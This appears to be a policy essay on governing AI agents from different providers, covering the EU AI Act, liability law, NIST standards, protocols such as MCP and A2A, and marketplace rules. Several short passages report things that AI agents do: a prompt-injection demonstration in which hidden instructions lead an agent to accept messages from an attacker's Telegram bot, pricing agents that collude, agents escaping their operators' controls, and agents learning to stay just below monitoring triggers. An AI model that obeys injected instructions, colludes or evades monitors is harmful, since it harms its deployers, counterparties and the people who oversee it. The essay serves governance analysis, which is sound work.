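Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what an agent does after its release. Nannini and colleagues claim that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot meet the Act's requirements. They base this claim on a distinction between kinds of change. An agent may choose among documented tools or learn within a session if the provider foresaw and tested this. If it updates its model's weights from use in a way the original assessment did not cover, the update may count as a substantial modification. The hardest case is an agent that builds up memory across sessions or combines its tools in ways nobody planned.

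A provider that cannot detect such drift cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did during the assessment, so Nannini and colleagues conclude that the provider fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. They trace the difficulty to the EU's general product rules, on which the Act builds. The Commission's guide to those rules treats changed software as a new product if the change alters the product's function, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, if it creates a new hazard or more risk, and if someone supplies or starts using the changed product. But nobody supplies an agent again when its memory grows, so it is unclear whether the test would ever apply to such a change.

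The reasoning holds, but it establishes less than it seems to. An agent whose changes nobody can trace will fail a traceability requirement almost by definition, so the argument's reach depends on how many such agents there are. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that measured several forms of drift in multi-agent systems, which suggests that better monitoring could trace at least some of it. Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, not proof that behaviour stays constant. Their statement that the requirements are already binding predates the Omnibus's postponement.

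Under the proposed remedy, the provider would take regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, monitor its behaviour against the original assessment, and reassess the agent whenever a measure passes a set threshold. An auditor could check all of this under the present law, so drift within a single agent is not a strong reason to change the Act.

A manufacturer's purchases can start to go wrong when the provider of a seller's agent updates it, even if the manufacturer's own purchasing agent has not changed. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system itself, so an update to another party's agent would probably not count. Lawmakers could require reassessment when the agents' joint outcomes change, whatever the cause.

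### Liability when agents choose other agents

All these proposals aim to prevent harm, while liability law decides who pays for it afterwards. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care even when no regulator is watching. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in June 2026, argues that liability law stops working this way when one agent splits up a task and hands the pieces to other companies' agents, because existing rules assume that a person chose that combination of agents when nobody did.

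California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses an easier problem by barring defendants that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that, when three companies' systems interact, the statute does not specify which company loses this defence. Its wording seems broad enough to remove the defence from all three. The more serious gap is that the statute still lets each company dispute causation and argue that the other two were at fault.

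Srinivasan examines three doctrines that might settle the matter. The component parts doctrine generally protects a company that supplies a sound part and places responsibility mainly on the assembler, unless the supplier played a substantial role in building the part into the finished product. Srinivasan notes that the doctrine assumes fixed parts that somebody selected in advance. In the late delivery, the purchasing agent dealt with the seller's agent, which booked the delivery company. The purchasing agent's provider selected neither the seller's agent nor the delivery company. A court might well also refuse to treat three companies' systems as one product.

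Respondeat superior makes an employer or other principal liable for wrongs that its agents commit within their authority. Srinivasan argues that the chain of authority breaks when AI agents delegate to one another across companies. This is less of a problem in the late delivery case, because each company deployed its own agent and could be held liable for it. But the doctrine only transfers liability for a wrong, and a wrong is hard to identify here because each agent followed its own system's instructions.

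The rules on joint tortfeasors, which cover several wrongdoers who contribute to one injury, fit best. The manufacturer's side could have defined "deadline" as an arrival date, and the seller's side could have asked what it meant. To divide the blame, a court would need the messages and both systems' definitions of the field. Srinivasan says most multi-agent systems do not keep adequate records of such handoffs. The best argument for her proposal to make logging mandatory at every handoff between agents is that a court cannot obtain records that nobody made. She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity that ties it to its developer.

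The manufacturer may not need these doctrines to recover the money it lost from the late delivery, since its natural claim is against the seller for breach of contract. Courts have long dealt with words that each side understood differently. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), an English court considered a sale of cotton due to arrive on a ship called the Peerless, when two ships of that name were sailing from Bombay months apart. The doctrines matter much more for people who have no contract with any of the companies, such as a patient at one of the small hospitals that ran out of antibiotics.

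For such cases, Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose among several ways to allocate liability. One is to presume, unless evidence shows otherwise, that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. This works when one agent hands out tasks to others, but the hospital shortage had no orchestrator. Joint and several liability would suit the patient better, because she could recover full damages from any company found liable and leave the companies to divide the cost. It would also give each company a reason to keep good records. However, a small provider might have to pay for a larger one's mistake, and the patient would still have to prove that somebody was at fault.

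European law is moving in a similar direction. Nannini and colleagues note that the revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. Under the Directive, courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that will be connected to the product at issue. A claimant could use this to argue that an agent is defective if it cannot cope with ordinary counterparties.

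American state laws on advanced AI mostly regulate each developer separately. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. A developer could discuss interactions with rivals' agents in those documents, but the Act does not require it to test for them. The Act's focus on mass casualties and billion-dollar damage would also exclude most failures between commercial agents. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, who would gain a defence against some injury claims, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither version would have given auditors the right to test two companies' agents together.

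## Standards written by industry and checked agent by agent

The third view relies on voluntary industry standards and separate checks of each agent, so auditors wouldn't need the right to test two companies' agents together.

### The case for checking one agent at a time

An auditor can hold a company responsible only for what the company controls. The manufacturer in the late-delivery case can show an auditor its purchasing agent's permissions, settings and logs, and can fix whatever the auditor finds. It can't do any of this for the seller's agent. If the manufacturer's certificate also depended on the seller's agent, the manufacturer could lose the certificate because of an update to that agent that it knew nothing about.

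Checks on single agents can also be reused. Suppose a market has 50 purchasing agents, 50 seller agents and 50 delivery agents. Checking each agent once takes 150 checks, while testing every possible trio takes 125,000 tests. When one provider updates its agent, checking that agent again takes one check, while retesting every trio that includes it takes 2,500 tests. A sensible regulator would not require tests of every trio, but even a sample would go out of date with each update.

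Supporters also share Nugteren's worry that a rule written too early may lock in a poor test. Jesse Dunietz leads AI standards policy at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), he said in May that the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate older predictive systems, which most companies still use. A voluntary standard is less likely to lock in a poor test, because companies can abandon the test without waiting for a legislature.

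Industry also has much of the expertise. At the same event, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that developers, even when they can't foresee every use, probably know more than many deployers about how to measure systems. Her point counts somewhat against Nugteren's division of labour, which gives deployers a large share of the testing.

A voluntary standard can still have force if customers or insurers demand it. NIST asked companies and researchers about agent security in early 2026, and respondents widely agreed that security concerns were holding back adoption (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*). A provider with a credible certificate would therefore have a commercial advantage.

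### NIST's initiative and its results so far

NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the initiative three pillars:

- industry-led standards, together with American leadership in international standards bodies
- open-source protocols that the developer community builds and maintains
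- research on the security and identity of agents

NIST's role is mostly to support others, and its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) does not make it an inspector of agents. Under the initiative, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines, while the National Science Foundation funds work on open-source protocols. The research pillar includes ways for agents to authenticate themselves to people and to one another.

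The NIST project most useful to auditors predates the initiative. NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, and in August 2025 it proposed "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with guidance for a particular use. This format suits auditors because the controls set specific requirements. The control on audit records, for example, requires each record to establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who or what was involved. Other controls leave a blank for a number, such as how long to keep the records, and an overlay can fill it in.

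NIST planned one control overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. In early December 2026, both were still listed as "proposed use cases" in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. (The project took this name in October, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Only the predictive AI overlay had even an annotated outline.

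A finished multi-agent overlay might still not cover the late delivery. The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. In that case, nobody stole or altered a message and every system stayed online, so a purchasing agent could satisfy all its security controls while the assembly line stood idle.

Work on agent identity has advanced further. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sought comments on a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) and received about 650 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) followed in October with ten principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026)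 summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter.

An auditor could check some of this quite easily, for example by revoking an agent's access and timing how long it can still place orders. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy every principle, and the practice guide with worked examples is not out yet. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* described the project as "potential" and invited comments.

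NIST, with the NSA and CISA, has also issued ten voluntary practices for responding when agents escape their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover training and evaluation at frontier developers, so they do not help with interactions between agents already in commercial use.

Ten months after the launch, auditors had no finished NIST standard for certifying a commercial agent. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) that standards are normally much more mature before his centre begins such a project. That is a fair explanation for the delay, but it also means that anyone who relies on this approach to standards has to accept a period in which companies deploy agents without an agreed check.

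Judging by responses to NIST's request for information, more time may not shift the focus to interactions between agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests in those filings, including an agent-specific overlay, limited credentials, monitoring with a way to undo actions, and standardised assessments. Most of these are practical because a company could apply them to its own agents alone, but they largely leave out interactions between different providers' agents.

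### What MCP and A2A standardise

Industry has moved faster on protocols, the shared rules software systems use to exchange messages. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. A server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. The model picks a tool, the application sends a structured request, and the server returns the result. Because the format is shared, one server can work with many applications.

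Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. An agent finds another through a published description called an agent card, sends it a message and may open a task. The task moves through set states, such as "working", "input required" and "completed". Neither agent has to reveal its model, memory or tools, which appeals to companies that want to trade without exposing their systems.

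| Issue | What the protocols specify | What happens in the late delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | How to find and call a tool or another agent | The order reaches the seller's agent |
| Message format | The structure of requests, replies and task updates | The deadline field contains a valid date |
| Authentication | How to present credentials, mostly through existing web standards | The seller can verify which account placed the order |
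| Shared meaning | Nothing on the business meaning of a field | One side means arrival and the other means dispatch |
| Conduct | How to ask for more input, but no duty to ask when a term is ambiguous | The seller's agent accepts without asking |
| Joint outcome | Nothing | The parts arrive three days late |

An auditor could test whether an agent follows either protocol, and all three agents in the late delivery would pass. The "input required" state, for example, gives the seller's agent a standard way to ask what "deadline" means, but the protocols leave it to the agent to recognise that the word is ambiguous.

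Industry standards can also define terms. UN/EDIFACT, an international standard for electronic business documents that dates from the 1980s, has separate codes for a requested delivery date and a requested shipment date. If the manufacturer and seller had used those codes correctly, the parts would have arrived on time. A trade association could write similar definitions for agents in its sector, and an auditor could check each agent against them separately. This is probably the best evidence for the third view, because a single-agent check would prevent a multi-agent failure.

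A dictionary of terms works when people know which terms cause misunderstandings and can agree on definitions. It wouldn't have prevented the hospital shortage, though, because the agents interpreted every order and price correctly.

### Three frameworks for interacting agents

Rules about conduct would have to come from broader frameworks. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, one of the first such frameworks from a government. It advises testing agents together as well as individually. An auditor could check whether a company had done this, but the company could comply by testing two of its own agents in a few easy conversations. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the government's announcement, called the framework a "living document" and said that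 IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agents. Auditors therefore had no official procedure or pass mark at launch.

In February, the University of California, Berkeley published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which extends NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk management. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) credits the profile with identifying real dangers, including collusion and misinformation that cascades from agent to agent. But it argues that the profile's controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address" because they build on methods designed for a single model.

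Naming collusion is only the first step towards a checkable requirement. A company could report that it had considered the risk, as signatories to the EU's Code of Practice can, and an auditor would have little basis to disagree. A checkable requirement might specify a test that runs two pricing agents against each other for 1,000 rounds, records every price, and fails them if average margins end more than 5% above the competitive level. These numbers are illustrative, and economists would argue about how to calculate the competitive level, but it is something an auditor could measure.

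AIUC-1 is a private certification scheme for agents, developed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for them. Its original 2025 requirements include having outside experts test an agent's tool calls at least every three months. This is the easiest of the three to check because it specifies what to test, who tests it and how often, and the testers' reports provide a record. Two auditors would readily agree on whether the tests took place, but they would also need a pass mark for each kind of tool call to agree on whether the agent did well enough.

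Placing an order with another company's agent is usually a tool call, so these tests could catch a purchasing agent that exceeds its budget. They would be much less likely to catch the misunderstanding over the deadline, because the purchasing agent had permission to place the order and placed it correctly. The easiest of the three requirements to check therefore covers only one side of the interaction. The Singapore and Berkeley documents address interaction more directly but leave more to the auditor's judgement.

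### Validating the parts and the assembled system

Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute makes the main objection to certifying agents individually. In *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), he accepts that existing security frameworks are a sound basis for access control and logging. But he argues that a framework that does not cover the behaviour of the whole system "produces a false sense of security", because agents that each pass certification can still cause harm in combination.

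His main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents created a "religion" and new malware that no agent's designer had intended. The example is weaker than he suggests, because people could tell their agents what to post, so it's hard to know how much the agents did unprompted.

His point about shared models is stronger. Suppose each of the dozen hospitals' agents has a 5% chance of over-ordering when it receives a message that stock is low. If the agents err independently, the chance that at least six over-order at once is about 1 in 90,000. If all twelve run on the same model and receive the same message, they may err together, and that chance could approach 1 in 20. Testing each agent individually would produce the same scores in both cases.

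Modular validation tries to meet this objection without giving up the benefits of separate checks. It has five steps:

1. The company registers each agent, with its version, model, tools and permissions.
2. It tests each agent alone.
3. It registers the assembled system as a separate item, with a list of its agents and the connections between them.
4. It tests the assembled system on joint outcomes.
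5. When an agent changes, it repeats that agent's tests and those of every system that contains it, but not the tests of unchanged agents.

Mallah's filing proposes an "AI Bill of Materials", which would help with the third step. This would be a mandatory list of the models, software, tools and third-party agents in a system, with their versions and known vulnerabilities. An auditor could compare the list with what the system is running.

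The fourth step is essential because scores for separate agents don't measure how well the whole system works. If three agents each succeed 99% of the time and fail independently, a chain of all three should succeed about 97% of the time. The three agents in the late delivery could each score 100% alone and still fail together.

Modular validation works well when one company controls how the agents are combined. The employer that added a reference-checking agent to its screening agent could register the pair, test them together and block any update until the updated pair passed the tests again. It could do this even if it bought the agents from different providers, as long as its contracts gave it test copies and notice of updates.

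The late delivery has no such owner. The manufacturer can complete the first two steps for its purchasing agent, but it can't register the whole assembly, because it doesn't know which version of the seller's agent will answer or that this agent will bring in a delivery company. The seller and the delivery company have the same problem. Each company could hold a valid certificate for its own agent even though nobody has tested, or even listed, the system the three agents form.

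Contracts can reduce this limitation. A manufacturer that buys from the same ten suppliers every month could require each to certify its agent, provide a test version and announce updates. That would cover many business purchases, but not a one-off order from an unfamiliar seller, and a small manufacturer may lack the bargaining power to demand it. Mallah also recommends adding simulated adversarial agents to the test environment, which requires no supplier's consent. However, he acknowledges that methods for detecting unplanned coordination between agents are at an early research stage and that nobody has validated one. This supports his claim that single-agent certificates are incomplete, but also the view that it is too early to require a particular system-level test.

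### Competing standards

Vendors that write their own standards may also end up with incompatible ones. NIST warned of a "fragmented ecosystem" when it launched its initiative, and the identity work shows how this could happen. Galluzzo reports that respondents recommended a range of protocols and tools, and disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones.

The usual reply is that companies have good reason to converge on shared standards, because an agent that can't communicate with others is worth less. Events so far mostly support this: IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a neutral host for open-source projects. Galluzzo also says that more respondents want to extend existing identity standards than to replace them.

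This reply is convincing for message formats but less so for conduct. Suppose one certification scheme requires a purchasing agent to wait up to ten minutes for a manager to approve a large order, while another requires seller agents to withdraw an offer after one minute to prevent hoarding. Both rules are sensible, and every agent could pass its own audit, but large orders between the two groups would often fail. The providers might not notice the conflict quickly, since the seller's provider would see only a slow buyer and the buyer's provider only an offer withdrawn too soon.

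Certification schemes also compete for customers, who may prefer the easiest test. Insurance provides some protection, because an insurer that certifies careless agents pays more claims. But this incentive is limited to losses the policy covers. A patient harmed by a medicine shortage, for example, might have no claim against any insured company.

Payment cards are an encouraging precedent. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks aligned their separate security programmes for merchants in a single standard, PCI DSS. Assessors check compliance company by company, much as the third view proposes for agents. The card networks could require every business that wanted to accept their cards to comply, but no one has that kind of control over agents that deal with each other directly.

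## Rules set by the marketplace or network where agents meet

Under the fourth view, the rules would come from a body with the kind of control over agents that card networks have over merchants. This could be the operator of an online marketplace, a freight exchange or a shared booking system, or a group of companies that jointly write the rules and run the shared systems. Either could turn away any agent whose deployer rejects the rules.

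### Why good behaviour by each agent is not enough

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) compares agents to a fleet of 100 fishing boats. A radio message warns of whales, and 90 boats turn back. The other 10 keep fishing and bring home a catch, so fewer captains may obey the next warning. Training every agent to behave well would help, but a provider whose agents hold back puts its customers at a disadvantage wherever other agents don't.

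The fleet is a thought experiment, but Reid and colleagues cite a simulation, GovSim, with a similar result. Language models given neutral instructions shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery. In most rounds they used it up quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But no agent can save a fishery by its own restraint if the others are emptying it, so Reid and colleagues want the shared rules to impose limits, such as quotas.

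Participants also see too little to detect some group behavior. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes a study in which he and his colleagues rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same name. The population settled on shared names and could develop a strong preference for one of them, even when no agent showed that preference individually. An auditor who examined each agent separately would have missed the group's preference.

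He also describes Project Deal, a week-long marketplace in which Anthropic's Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees. In some runs, a stronger model represented some people and a weaker one represented others. People with the stronger model got better prices, but those with the weaker one did not notice and rated their deals about as fair as the others did. Only someone who could compare deals across the market could have spotted the difference.

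The hospital shortage is probably the best case for this view. Each hospital sees its own orders and the distributor's rising price. A purchasing platform that all twelve hospitals used would see orders for one antibiotic multiply within hours, and could limit each hospital to a week's supply. The distributor also sees the orders, but it earns more as the price rises.

Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* compares the AI Act's evaluation of individual models with the way regulators examined individual banks before the financial crisis. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Article 72(2) of the Act requires some analysis of interactions. But each provider does that analysis with its own data, much as each bank once assessed its own risks.

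### Three tiers of shared governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys and controls every agent. It can trust the agents to the extent that it knows how they were built.

In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have all accepted. They may negotiate the rules themselves, or a mediator such as a marketplace may set them. Each organisation still governs its own agents but relies on the common rules to govern the others'.

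In open environments such as the public internet, agents meet without common rules. A company may not know who controls the agent on the other side, or even whether it is dealing with an agent.

A company can do less about a problem in each successive tier. Suppose a seller's agent starts to misread orders. If the same company owns both the buyer's and the seller's agents, it can correct the faulty one. In a marketplace, the buyer can stop its agent from dealing with the seller, but the seller has to correct the faulty agent or the operator has to suspend it. On the open internet, the buyer can still stop dealing with the seller, but the faulty agent may come back under another name.

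Mistakes are also harder to undo when the agents belong to different companies. A manager can cancel an order between two departments, but an order placed with another company binds the buyer unless the seller agrees to cancel or a contract or court allows it. Agents can make commitments in seconds, faster than people can cancel them by any of these routes.

A deployer acting alone can cap its agent's spending or restrict its tools in any tier. It needs other organisations to run joint evaluations, produce signed logs that investigators can combine, and respond to incidents together.

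A company chooses its tier by deciding where to deploy an agent, regardless of how capable the agent is. The manufacturer in the late-delivery example could restrict its purchasing agent to a marketplace with suitable rules. An auditor could check this restriction in the agent's settings.

### What the operator writes and what it builds

Reid and colleagues divide a shared framework into an agreement layer, which consists of the terms that bind the organisations, and an infrastructure layer, which consists of the systems through which their agents interact.

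The agreement defines terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment", sets standards of conduct for agents, and names who decides disputes and on what evidence. Without a dispute rule, the manufacturer and the seller could each show that its agent had followed its own system's definition of "deadline", and neither would have to concede. The agreement can also impose duties that participants would rather avoid. For example, sellers profit from collusion, so few would monitor their own pricing agents unless their competitors had to do so too.

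Infrastructure can enforce some rules automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest several controls of this kind:

- An enforced message format rejects orders that lack required information.
- Confirmation of terms requires both agents to restate the deal before either commits to it.
- A clearance period delays the deal's effect so that people have time to cancel.
- Population-level monitoring looks for patterns across all the agents in the marketplace.
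- Circuit breakers slow or stop activity when a measurement passes a set limit.

A message format alone would not have prevented the late delivery. Confirmation could also fail, because two agents can both restate "deadline: 14 May" and mean different things by it. The agents would have to confirm the outcome, such as "500 units at the buyer's factory by 14 May". An auditor could then sample 200 completed orders and check that each has two matching confirmations with a place and date of arrival.

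### A purchase under an outdated limit

Reid and colleagues describe a case in which a company sends a purchasing agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware, with permission to spend up to $20,000. Server maintenance stretches the negotiation over a few days. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access-management system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

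Suppose the price was $16,000. A common vocabulary wouldn't help, because $16,000 already means the same thing to both sides. The message format would accept the order, and the two agents' confirmations would match. To catch the mistake, the marketplace would have to send the confirmation to someone who knows the new limit, or to the buyer's access-management system. A one-day clearance period would also work if the buyer checks pending deals against its current limits during that day.

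The simplest fix is for the purchasing agent to check its limit again immediately before it commits. An auditor could test this by lowering the limit halfway through a simulated negotiation, and wouldn't need another company's agent to do so. This makes the case weaker support for marketplace rules, because the single-agent checks of the third view would catch the same fault. But a marketplace could protect every buyer, including those that never audit their agents, for example by rejecting any commitment that lacks an authorisation issued by the buyer's system within the last minute.

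If cancelling is free, a clearance period also lets a purchasing agent order the same parts from five sellers and cancel four of the orders. To prevent this, the operator would need to charge a cancellation fee or limit open orders.

| Control | Late delivery | Purchase above the limit | Hospital shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Prevents it by defining "deadline" | No effect | No effect |
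| Enforced message format | Helps once the field has a single meaning | Helps if every commitment needs a fresh authorisation | No effect |
| Confirmation of terms | Catches it if both agents state the arrival date | Catches it if somebody compares the price with the current limit | No effect, because every order is accurate |
| Clearance period | Helps if somebody notices the dispatch date | Helps if the buyer reviews pending deals | Helps if somebody warns the hospitals in time |
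| Population-level monitoring | May reveal a pattern after many late deliveries | No effect on a single purchase | Detects the surge in orders |
| Circuit breaker | No effect | No effect | Can limit or pause orders |

### Monitoring the whole population

Monitoring the whole population of agents matters most when each agent's conduct looks acceptable. Reid and colleagues imagine a retail marketplace whose terms forbid collusion. Several sellers tell their pricing agents to maximise profit. Each agent learns that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so prices climb without the sellers exchanging any messages.

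In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, cited by Baronchelli, simple learning algorithms came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same in simulations with agents built on language models, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions altered how far prices rose. A provider that tests its pricing agent under one set of instructions could therefore learn little about how the agent will price once a deployer rewrites them.

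Reid and colleagues suggest that the operator look for synchronised price changes and bids that reinforce one another, and suspend the agents involved. But prices also move together for innocent reasons. If a wholesaler charges every seller 10% more, all of them may raise their prices on the same day. Researchers could study the German petrol stations' margins because they had a good measure of what petrol cost. A marketplace usually knows its sellers' prices but not their costs, so automatic suspension could punish honest sellers.

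The operator may also benefit from the problem it is supposed to detect. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale can earn more when prices rise, as long as sales don't fall too far. Reid and colleagues largely set this issue aside, because they study failures between agents rather than failures of markets, and they treat a platform that enters its own agents as another participant. An auditor would also have to examine the operator, including every alarm it decided to ignore.

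Circuit breakers are easier to specify. The operator can first limit how often agents act and then pause the whole system if the problem gets worse. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger from participants so that agents cannot learn to stay just below it. An auditor can still check a hidden trigger if the operator discloses it to them in advance, which also stops the operator from changing it after an incident.

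### What financial markets have already tried

Stock and futures exchanges have long dealt with algorithms that react to one another. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, explained the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 in a joint report that September. A large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

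An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The exchange could pause trading without knowing which algorithm was at fault, whereas regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader whose fake orders, they said, had contributed to the crash.

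The pause covered only the futures. Selling had already spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. US regulators and exchanges then introduced a rule that every exchange must pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. Another rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. This market-wide rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

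A badly designed circuit breaker can add to a panic. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it closed the market early twice. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. This is a reason to hide an agent marketplace's triggers, although stock exchanges publish theirs so that investors know the rules.

EU trading venues must also require conformance tests. Under a delegated regulation that has applied since 2018, a member must run these tests before it deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm. The tests check whether the member's system and the venue's system exchange and process messages properly. Separately, the member must certify that it has tested the algorithm to avoid disorderly trading, and explain how it tested it. The venue must provide an environment for testing against disorderly trading.

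An auditor can easily check whether a member completed a conformance test before each update. But the test covers one member's connection to the venue and doesn't show how competitors' algorithms behave together. All three agents in the late delivery could pass an equivalent test.

The Flash Crash also showed how hard it was to reconstruct trading from separate records. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to create the consolidated audit trail, a central database that follows orders for US shares and options from placement to execution or cancellation. Brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020. It costs more than $100 million a year to run, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for dividing the cost. A marketplace for agents could build in this kind of record-keeping from the start, which should be cheaper than connecting thousands of existing systems.

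Circuit breakers carry over best from financial exchanges, because an operator can pause activity before anybody has found the cause. But they need a suitable measurement to trigger the pause. An exchange can watch a price that changes every second, and a medicine platform could watch orders per hour. It is much harder to set a numerical trigger for a screening agent that rejects applicants who took parental leave. A pause could also do harm if a hospital urgently needed an antibiotic, so the platform would need an exception for emergencies.

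Cancelling trades would work less well in agent marketplaces. Exchanges could reverse trades after the Flash Crash because the trades were entries in accounts. A marketplace can cancel an order during a clearance period, but it can't recover confidential customer data that an agent has already disclosed. An audit trail would also be harder to build because agents may negotiate in free text that contains business secrets, while trading algorithms send a small set of standard messages.

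The largest difference is that US law requires stock exchanges to enforce their rules on members, under the SEC's supervision, while most operators of agent marketplaces would choose their own rules and decide how strictly to apply them. Lawmakers can put duties on operators. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, already requires online marketplaces to collect information about traders' identities before letting them sell to consumers, but it has no specific requirement to test or monitor how traders' agents interact. The fourth view would therefore probably need new legislation as well, unless customers or insurers forced operators to adopt good rules.

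### Agents that meet where nobody is in charge

Many interactions have no operator. If the manufacturer's agent emails the seller's agent directly, nobody can enforce a message format or impose a clearance period. Agents can also leave a well-run marketplace after meeting there. For example, a seller's agent could offer 5% off to finish the deal by email, and the buyer would lose the marketplace's protection.

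Reid and colleagues call this "substrate escape". They cite a security demonstration in which researchers at Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new connection to the messaging service Telegram and accept messages from an attacker's bot. An operator can forbid outside deals, and a deployer can limit its agent to approved services, but neither can control the agent of a company that never joined.

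Having several operators also makes it harder to resolve disputes and coordinate pauses. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If one platform pauses activity, agents may move to another, which is why a common rule for shares was so important after 2010. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought operators together to arrange pauses across platforms, and that an operator that stopped everyone's activity might lack legal protection.

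Baronchelli prefers to divide powers among institutions, as markets do. For agents, this could mean that each marketplace handles its own pauses while an independent body settles disputes between marketplaces. This division would also reduce the conflict of interest of an operator that earns a commission on the deals it judges. Someone would still have to give the independent body authority over companies that disliked its decisions.

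Reid and colleagues offer two options for open environments. A company can restrict its agent so tightly that an unknown counterparty can do little damage, for example by letting a service agent give only standard answers. Or it can join what they call polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same domain and participants voluntarily adopt common standards. An agent would look for others that follow the same standard, check through public infrastructure that they do, and treat the rest as untrusted.

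Most of that infrastructure is immature. In a reputation system, for example, one party can create many agents that praise one another. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. A buyer that counted favourable reviews there could mistake one owner's agents for many satisfied customers. Reid and colleagues found no deployed reputation system that both resists fake identities and corrects for language models' tendency to overweight praise when summarising reviews.

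Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections, as a model for agent credentials. They attribute its almost universal use to its free, automated service. No equivalent issuer exists for agents. Let's Encrypt also had help from the main web browsers, which began to warn visitors about sites without a secure connection, so website owners who ignored the standard risked losing visitors. A voluntary scheme for agents may lack that kind of pressure.

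Payment networks could put similar pressure on agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise when an agent made a purchase. A card network could go further and refuse payments from agents that don't follow a common standard, even when buyer and seller meet outside any marketplace. This would cover many consumer purchases, but not a manufacturer's purchase of 500 parts by bank transfer, or an exchange that involves no payment, such as an applicant's agent answering a screening agent's questions.

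## Whether tests can predict what agents from different providers do together

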